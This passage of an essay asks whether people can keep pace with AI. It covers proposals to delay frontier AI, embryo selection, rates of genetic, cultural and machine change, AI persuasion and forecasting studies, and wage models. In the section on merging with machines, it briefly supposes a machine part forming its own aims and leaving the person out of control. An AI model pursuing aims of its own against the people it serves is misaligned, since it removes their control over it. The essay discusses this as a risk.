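David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, opposes even Amodei's milder plan. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that large laboratories can afford assessments and audits because they spread the cost over a single family of models, but that the many small companies that adapt models for particular businesses cannot. He would rely on product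 liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported in September that he also told the worried laboratories to slow down on their own.

Sacks is right that compliance costs often favour large companies. But this objection is weaker against the waiting period than it would be against rules covering every small model, because the waiting period would apply only to frontier models and would mostly delay the largest companies. His advice to slow down voluntarily also ignores the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that stops alone may lose its place. Liability works badly for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and a court can't undo one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting regulation in addition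 to liability, and agrees that liability alone is not enough.

### Comparing the two routes

| Proposal | What it might achieve | Who must agree | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 6 IQ points, once the child grows up | Parents, doctors and regulators | IVF, testing and unequal access |
| Merging with machines | Two decades of keeping pace, if Kurzweil is right | Users and medical regulators | Inventing it, and perhaps losing the human part |
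| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | One company | Part of its lead |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 to 5 months | Congress | Slower progress and weaker competition with China |
| Delay until 2040 | More than a decade | At least the United States and China | Years without some of AI's benefits |

Enhancement is easier to begin than slowing AI because it needs no treaty, and parents can choose an embryo without anyone else's agreement. But they can't make the child grow up faster, and the benefits would go first to families who could afford them. Slowing AI could help everyone at once, including people who never use it, but the proposals that would give people enough time to adapt need rivals to trust each other. Delay could also do harm that is easy to overlook. If AI would have found a cure for a disease in 2030, a delay until 2040 could mean ten more years of deaths from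 it.

Even the longest delay in the table would be too short for a new generation to grow up. A child conceived at the end of 2026 would be only 13 at the end of 2040. Governments could make better use of those years by training officials, improving oversight and helping workers.

VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. If the limit really depended on what people could do, better education and tools would let AI advance further without leaving people behind. It would again be hard to measure the limit and to get every capable developer to accept it.

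### Keeping up or being replaced

A child who gains six IQ points from embryo selection is still human, and many siblings already differ by at least that much. A patient who speaks through an implant is the same person as before. Larger changes are harder to classify, partly because they would also affect people who did not choose them.

In his final book, quoted in de Haldevang's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, Hawking predicted that some people would break the laws against genetic engineering and redesign themselves. Others would not be able to compete, and he wrote, "Presumably, they will die out, or become unimportant." If he was right, enhancement might let some people keep up with machines while most fell behind both the machines and the enhanced people.

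Kurzweil didn't think the merger he forecast would replace people. He argued that all machine intelligence ultimately comes from human thought, so the merged minds would be the next step in human civilisation's evolution. But the same is true of the intelligence in every machine that people design, including one with no human part. By that standard machines could never replace people, even if they killed everyone, so we can't use it to judge whether a merged person has kept up.

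A more useful test is whether the person's wishes still decide what the merged mind does. Someone whose brain does only a millionth of the thinking could pass if the machine part faithfully pursued aims that the person could still understand and change, much as a head of state directs millions of people. If the machine part formed its own aims, the person would no longer be in control. Merging therefore still requires getting machines to do what people want, and it makes it harder for people to separate from them if they don't.

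## How fast genes, cultures and machines change

Hawking based his argument on the premise that machine abilities grow faster than human ones. His evidence was that biological evolution is slow, and geneticists can say fairly precisely how slow it is.

### Genes

The *selection coefficient*, written *s*, measures how much better one gene variant does than its alternative. If *s* is 0.05, the variant leaves about 5 per cent more copies of itself in each generation. The ratio between the two then grows like money earning 5 per cent interest. If *s* stays the same, the time the variant takes to rise from a share *p*₀ of all copies to a share *p*₁ is:

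*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) ÷ (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))] generations

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a variant rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, its ratio to the alternative grows 891-fold, from 1:99 to 9:1, and ln 891 is about 6.8. If *s* is 0.05, the rise takes 136 generations, or about 3,800 years at 28 years each. If *s* is 0.02, it takes 340 generations, or about 9,500 years.

A new mutation takes even longer than this to spread, because it starts as a single copy. In a population of 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies of each gene, it would take about 242 generations to reach 90 per cent at the higher rate, and most new mutations disappear by chance long before then. A variant that helps only people who inherit it from both parents spreads even more slowly while it is rare.

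The best-known example of fast human evolution is *lactase persistence*, the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after childhood. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down, after weaning. In most European adults who can digest lactose, the ability comes from a single DNA change near the lactase gene. Milk residues in pottery show that people in Anatolia and southeastern Europe used milk around 9,000 years ago, but ancient DNA shows that the variant was still rare in Europe 5,000 years later. Today most northern Europeans carry it. A rise that fast requires a selection coefficient of a few per cent, which is very strong for people. Even so, herders had milk for thousands of years before most of them could drink it comfortably. Long before the variant became common, they could avoid much of the problem by making cheese and yoghurt, which contain less lactose.

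Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, searched for other examples in the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years. Migration can make a variant more common even if it gives no advantage, so they tested whether when people lived helped predict their variants after accounting for ancestry. They found 479 places in the genome, including the one around the lactase gene, where selection had almost certainly acted, compared with at most 21 in any earlier study.

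Human genes have changed more in the past ten thousand years than earlier studies could detect, but most of the changes were slow. Outside a cluster of immune genes called the HLA region, the median selection coefficient was 0.86 per cent. At that rate, a gene variant takes about 790 generations, or 22,000 years, to rise from 1 to 90 per cent frequency. Even at the strongest coefficient outside the region, 4.3 per cent, the same rise would take about 4,400 years.

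Selection can also change direction. One variant of the TYK2 gene rose from almost nothing about 9,000 years ago to about 9 per cent of copies 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent. People with two copies of the variant are very likely to develop tuberculosis, and Akbari and colleagues suggest that it became harmful when the diseases people faced changed. A variant that helped people deal with today's AI could become useless within a few years, long before it had time to spread.

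Small shifts in many genetic variants can together change a trait faster than a single variant usually can. Akbari and colleagues report changes of around one standard deviation over ten thousand years in several genetic scores, including scores that are associated today with better results on cognitive tests. They warn that researchers measured these associations in industrial societies, so it is unclear how the variants affected people in the past. If the change had amounted to a full standard deviation of IQ, or 15 points, it would have averaged 0.04 points a generation over some 357 generations, less than a hundredth of the estimated gain from choosing among ten embryos. Even that rate is too high, because such scores capture only part of the differences between people.

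Natural selection also works only through differences in how many descendants people leave. For humans to adapt genetically to AI, people who cope badly with it would need to have fewer surviving children than others for a hundred generations or more.

### Culture

Culture has two advantages over genes. People can improve a tool on purpose, whereas mutations are random. People can also copy the improvement from anyone, whereas genes pass only from parents to children. But culture may not always change faster. Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years, while the bodies of finches in the Galápagos Islands change measurably from one year to the next.

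Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, gives both examples and then compares the two speeds systematically. He collected 573 rates of change in the size of human artefacts, such as stone points, clay pipes, cooking pots and houses, and 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He expressed all of them in *darwins*. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, in a million years:

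rate in darwins = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| ÷ Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average size at the beginning and the end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. The average rate was 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these averages are hard to compare because both kinds of rate fall as the time between measurements grows. If a style of spear point gets longer for a century and shorter for the next, it shows little change over the two centuries. Sizes also have practical limits, however much time passes between measurements.

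Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared them over equal intervals.

| Time between measurements | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Over a year, artefacts change about one and a half times as fast as animals, and over a thousand years nearly six times as fast. But artefacts change far less over a thousand years than their one-year rate would suggest. A 5-centimetre spear point that grew by 2.2 per cent every year would be about 141,000 kilometres long after a thousand years. If it grew by the typical amount for that period, it would be about 7 centimetres long.

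The same effect can make history seem to accelerate. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more closely than ancient ones, so they measure recent changes over shorter intervals and get higher rates. Perreault thinks this explains at least part of the impression that material culture has sped up. Comparing this year's technological change with the average pace of the Stone Age is misleading for the same reason, although technology may well have actually sped up.

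The study is limited as evidence about adaptation because it compares artefacts with the bodies of other animals, not with human genes, and a longer spear point is not necessarily a better one. Many of the fastest biological rates also come from species that live for only months. When Perreault recalculated the rates per generation, using 20 years for a human generation, culture was faster over every interval. Culture therefore lets a species that lives for decades change at speeds otherwise possible only for short-lived ones.

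The speed of cultural change also depends heavily on what has to change. According to *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, farming and cities took thousands of years to spread, whereas new electronic gadgets spread in months. Farming required whole communities to change how they lived, while a gadget mostly fits into its owner's existing life. The pace is also uneven. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes an archaeological record in which long periods of little change alternate with short bursts, with smaller bursts inside the quiet periods. An average over such a record is a poor guide to how fast people can change when they have a strong reason to.

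### Machines

The most widely used measure of machine progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The longer trend was slower, with a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, or less than fourfold growth in a year, even on the revised tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026.

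To measure a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

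The human times also come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on a first day. An employee who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so the same AI system would have a shorter horizon if measured against that employee.

Exact horizons are very uncertain for the best systems, because METR has had few tasks long enough to challenge them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too cautious. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment and colleagues have since used longer tasks and found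 horizons of up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's original forecast, although the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons, because an error that stretches every horizon equally leaves the growth rate unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The people who attempted the harder tasks may also have been more skilled, but this possible bias remains untested. If they were, their times were too short, and the horizons of recent systems have grown faster than METR reports.

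A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This doesn't account for the recent growth, because the best systems had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling beyond that length.

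A more serious doubt is whether progress on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle in the company's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If so, the gap between tests and practice is widening. Progress on judgment is even harder to measure, since nobody can say how many doublings an improvement represents. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff rated AI evaluations designed by models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rate those designed by the best models "borderline above the bar".

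How fast machines improve also depends on whether they can write out their reasoning. Like people, they do much better when they can. Without written reasoning, leading models can manage questions that take people about three minutes, and that length has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

Computing power grows more slowly than METR's horizon. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure, the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. But this measures an input to AI rather than what AI can do. Developers also find better methods, now with AI's help, so the speed of progress may change. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which supplied the estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence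 that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

### Ninety-three doublings

These speeds cannot all be put on one scale. Perreault could compare spear points with finches because both have a length in millimetres. A time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long a person needs for it, while a selection coefficient concerns how many copies a gene leaves. A horizon that grows tenfold in a year has a rate of about 2.3 million darwins, roughly a hundred times Perreault's typical one-year rate for artefacts, but this figure is meaningless. If METR had scored the same systems by the share of tasks they passed, the score could never exceed 100 per cent, and the growth rate would look completely different.

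We can still count how many times one process repeats while another happens once, but this also gives implausible results over long periods. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 93 times in a human generation of 28 years. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach tasks that take a skilled person about 38 trillion trillion years, far longer than the universe's age of about 14 billion years.

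The measure would stop making sense long before that. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, and at the present rate the horizon would pass that length in 2030. METR could not test whether it had, since nobody can spend a whole career on one test task. As with Perreault's spear points, a rate measured over a short time seldom lasts for a long one. The comparison is imperfect because METR follows only the best systems, which rarely get worse. Still, growth can slow when money, electricity or suitable training tasks run short.

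None of this means that progress will stop soon, and Hawking's premise requires far fewer than 93 doublings. If the trend lasted only three more years, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold, to some 14 years of full-time work.

### What the slowness of genes leaves open

Machines therefore change much faster than human genes, though there is no common unit for measuring exactly how much faster. But this has been true of nearly all technology for a long time. In the ten generations since the 1740s, before James Watt improved the steam engine, a gene variant with a selection coefficient of 2 per cent would have risen in frequency from 50 to about 55 per cent. Over the same period, people with almost the same genes learned to cure infections, fly and build computers.

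Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2025 that culture is overtaking genes as the main way in which people adapt. One reason is that a cultural solution can remove the need for a genetic one. Spectacles let short-sighted people hunt, drive and raise children, so natural selection has less opportunity to improve eyesight. But culture can also lead to genetic change. Dairy farming gave lactase persistence its advantage, and Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune traits became stronger in the Bronze Age, perhaps because people lived in larger populations and closer to their animals. In both cases, genes changed over thousands of years after people changed how they lived.

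Biology still matters because it limits how fast people can learn. A new phone can spread in months partly because its owner has little to learn, but a surgeon needs years of training. If, every few months, machines changed what surgeons need to know, the length of that training would be an obstacle.

Machines are also part of culture. People design them, write down how they work and copy one another's improvements, as they did with spear points. Comparing culture with machines therefore means comparing a fast-changing part of culture with slower parts, as Ogburn did.

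METR's time horizon doesn't measure how fast people are improving, because it compares successive AI systems with a fixed set of human task times. If an engineer with an AI assistant now does in an hour what used to take a day, the time horizon doesn't change. Nobody has a comparable record of how quickly people's abilities grow when they can use the latest tools. The measurements support Hawking's first premise well if "human abilities" means what people can do without AI, but they don't yet settle whether it holds for people who work with AI.

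## Whether people stay useful when machines improve

The second premise of the argument that people will become obsolete is that roles pass to whoever performs them better. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will perform much better than well-trained people at most things. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a computer's calculating speed gives it a decisive advantage. They made two testable predictions, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They also predicted that it would not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

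### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

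The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
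|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one percentage point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

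Slowing the AI down worked much better. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

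In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results don't strictly refute the prediction. Changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interest, and giving a few pence to children in need isn't necessarily either. Narayanan and Kapoor also had in mind teams with tools, whereas the debaters worked alone and could not paste in prepared answers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

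But the experiments count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Persuasion turned out to resemble chess in that the AI won by being fast. A debater with AI software could presumably match it by sending whatever the software wrote, but then it is hard to say what the debater would be contributing.

### Forecasting

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

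The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best AI models by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026. By July 2026, months earlier than expected, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

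Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. The institute had to extrapolate to compare those scores with newer AI systems, and it admits that the method gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right about the data.

The market questions also have a problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, reanalysed the scores and found that 442 entries did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. A high score on these questions may therefore mainly show that a forecaster knows when to stick to the market price.

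Live contests avoid the problem of old human scores. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. Chance could easily explain the summer gap. The four best individual forecasters were still human, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

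The best AI forecasts about as well as teams of trained people, and not meaningfully better, so the forecasting prediction has held so far. *AI is not normal technology* judged both predictions already false or soon to be, which was premature for this one. Whether it keeps holding depends partly on how predictable the world is. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI will level off at or slightly above the standard of the best people if they are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, but otherwise it could go far beyond them. Some kinds of forecast also remain largely untested. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

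Human forecasters could lose most of their work even if AI only matches their accuracy. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A client who can get equally good forecasts from software within minutes has little reason to hire the team.

### People working with AI

People who can't beat a machine may still improve its results by working with it. The usual example is chess. In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue as world champion, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. He had recently beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but when both men had computers they drew 3–3, because the computers removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The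 amateurs were unusually good at judging which program to trust in each position.

This partnership lasted only while the programs had weaknesses that people could spot. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who changes their moves usually makes them worse. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, games between leading players nearly always end in draws.

Research on other tasks shows a similar pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did better together when the people were the stronger partner. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In another, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews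 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. Working together hurt performance most on decisions and went better when creating things such as text, where people can edit a draft instead of accepting or rejecting it whole.

As AI gets better, it becomes harder for people to improve on its answers. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI corrects a mistake if the AI was wrong and creates one if it was right, so overruling helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person does it. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, the person must find cases where it is more than five times as likely to be wrong as usual. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they must find cases where it is more than fifty times as likely. Some people can do this, especially if they know something the AI doesn't, but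 a general sense that the answer looks odd won't be enough.

People can also fail to benefit from an AI that can give the right answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. When AI models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Many of those using the models left out important symptoms or missed the right suggestion in the reply. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the experiment shows that people's ability with tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to count, can be much lower than the ability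 of the tool alone.

A job does not necessarily disappear when a machine gets better at its most visible task. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Cheaper and faster scan reading can also increase the demand for scans. The second premise is therefore too simple for a role that combines many tasks, although it may hold for each task separately.

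### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have a reason to expect people to find work even if machines outperform them at everything. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making every product. Each should concentrate on its *comparative advantage*, the product it can make while giving up less of other products than the other country would.

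Suppose that in an hour a machine can translate 100 pages or inspect 20 engine parts, while a person can translate 2 pages or inspect 1 part. In the time it takes to inspect one part, the machine could translate 5 pages and the person only 2. If the machine's owner pays the person the value of 4 pages to inspect a part, the machine can translate 5 pages instead. The owner gains the value of one page and the person earns twice as much as by translating, so both benefit even though the machine is faster at both tasks.

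Suppose that anyone can rent the machine for $1 an hour. A translated page then costs 1 cent and an inspection costs 5 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than 5 cents for an inspection, so the person can earn at most 5 cents an hour. That is still better than the 2 cents an hour available from translating, so the theory is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on.

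The person's wage depends on the price of machine time. If the machine cost $400 an hour, the same person could earn up to $20. People therefore benefit when machines are scarce, and their maximum wage falls as machines get cheaper. Cheap machines would also lower the prices of many goods, so a small wage might buy more than it does now. Food may not get cheaper in the same way, because growing it takes land and energy that the machines' owners may want for other purposes.

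### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role shrank and then disappeared when tractors arrived. The comparison is disturbing partly because earlier inventions had increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses had to take them to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and reached about 26 million in the 1910s. Lorries and tractors then took over the remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

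Horses had a comparative advantage too, since there was surely some task at which they were least inferior to tractors. But their work was worth less than their hay, so farmers stopped breeding them.

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, and a worker who loses a job but owns enough shares may end up richer. Ownership protects only people who own a lot, though, and most families get most of their income from work. People can also vote to tax the owners, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protection may weaken if governments no longer need their citizens' work or taxes.

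People can also retrain. Horses could only pull and carry, but the grandchildren of farm workers became nurses, electricians and programmers. This is the best reason to doubt Leontief's fear that machines will replace people as they replaced horses. But retraining only helps if there are still jobs to retrain for. If AI learns new occupations faster than people do, a worker could begin a three-year course for a job that machines take over in the second year.

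The number of horses fell because their owners had no more use for them. Employers don't decide how many people are born, so people can go on having children even if they lose their economic usefulness. The comparison with horses is therefore a much better guide to what could happen to wages than to whether people could die out.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built a model in which machines could displace workers as they displaced horses. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. The economy needs all the tasks together, much as a restaurant needs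 both cooking and washing-up, so doing far more of one task is of little use without the others.

With the values that Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, output is:

*Y* = 0.5 ÷ [*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*]

Here *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of workers, in units that make *L* equal 1. The wage is the extra output that one more worker would add. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of machines. If that number stays fixed, the equation gives:

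| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 |

At first, automation almost triples the wage, because machines take over the simplest tasks and people concentrate on the tasks that limit output. Once automation passes 58 per cent, the same number of people must crowd into fewer tasks, and each additional worker adds less. At about 82 per cent, there are more workers than the remaining tasks require. Some have to do work that machines can also do, and from then on a worker earns no more than a unit of machinery. Wages collapse before machines can do everything, and because output never falls, the economy looks healthy while this happens.

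More machines would help the workers, because whatever only people can do becomes more valuable when there is more of everything else. In the model, wages therefore depend on a race between automation, which lowers them in its later stages, and the building of new machines, which raises them. If automation continues at its traditional pace and some tasks always remain, wages and output both grow indefinitely, output at about 2 per cent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse, while output eventually grows at 18 per cent a year. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of work but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, after people have built enough machines.

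A recovery in the ninth year is little comfort to someone who loses a career in the second. Temporary collapses may be the most likely kind, because they don't require AI to master everything.

The model is a way of thinking about the future, not a forecast. Korinek and Suh assume the pace of automation, and they chose the starting figure of 61 per cent of tasks performed by machines to match labour's present share of income rather than measuring it directly. The model also treats everyone as a single household that owns all the machines, so it can't show who would benefit from the 18 per cent growth. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek suggests giving a small share of the rapidly growing output to workers whose labour has lost value.

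A society can also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Chess suggests that some jobs can survive this way, since audiences still follow human champions even though a phone can beat them. But few people earn a living from chess, and audiences couldn't support a whole workforce. A society would probably also have to reserve ordinary work that customers could get more cheaply from a machine.

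### A smaller share without lower wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about the importance of human work. He separates *bottleneck* work, which is essential for continued economic growth, from *supplementary* work, which people value but growth does not require. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any task given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

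Machines therefore end up doing all the bottleneck work. If people alone did one essential task, their output would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, which would hold back the whole economy. As computing became abundant, it would become worthwhile to use some of it on that task too. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, though the theory may seem to suggest leaving some of the work to people. Restrepo adds that in Ricardo's theory a large country trading with a small one may have to produce both goods itself, and here the machines are the large country.

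People can still work alongside the machines and earn money. A worker is worth the computing that an employer would otherwise need to do the same job, so that cost becomes the ceiling on the wage. But the total amount of computing grows and the number of people does not, so labour's share of all income can be no larger than:

human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing)

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If computing grew to 10³⁰ operations a second, eight billion brains would make up less than 1 per cent of the total even at the higher estimate, and most of the income would go to the computers' owners.

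Total wages need not fall, however. Restrepo imagines moving a group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they would work and produce exactly as people did before. If workers outside earned less than that in total, moving some of them into the zone would raise output. No such gain is possible in a competitive economy that already puts everyone to their best use, so workers as a whole must earn at least as much as before.

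Restrepo's result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's collapse because Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after the collapse fall back to what they were when machines could do nothing (0.50 in both the first and last rows of the table). People lose the much higher wage in between, which they earned because machines had made their remaining work more valuable. Restrepo's guarantee therefore doesn't protect today's wages, since today's workers already depend on many machines.

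It also fails if land, energy or other resources are scarce, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the machines' owners for them. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of these resources. He also accepts that individual workers could lose heavily, particularly if AI gains new skills suddenly while computing is cheap. Pay would then drop at once for workers with those skills, while workers whose jobs machines could not yet do would temporarily earn a premium.

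Two replies dispute the assumption that AI will be able to do everything important. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that at least one essential physical task always requires people. In one standard model of the economy, labour then keeps a fixed share of income however capable the machines become. If physical work has a weight of 30 per cent in production, for example, workers continue to receive 30 per cent of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the machines' work will remain the bottleneck, so people will still be needed to set goals, verify results and accept liability.

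Both replies follow from their assumptions, but neither assumption looks safe. Robots are improving, and even if machines can't do a particular task this decade, they may be able to later. People can check work only if they can tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as machines surpass them. Liability is the most durable of the suggestions because it doesn't depend on people's ability. A court can require a person to answer for a decision even if a machine would have made a better one.

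### Early signs in the job market

People at the start of their careers may be the first to lose jobs to AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, lists an August article about a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19 per cent in fields affected by AI.

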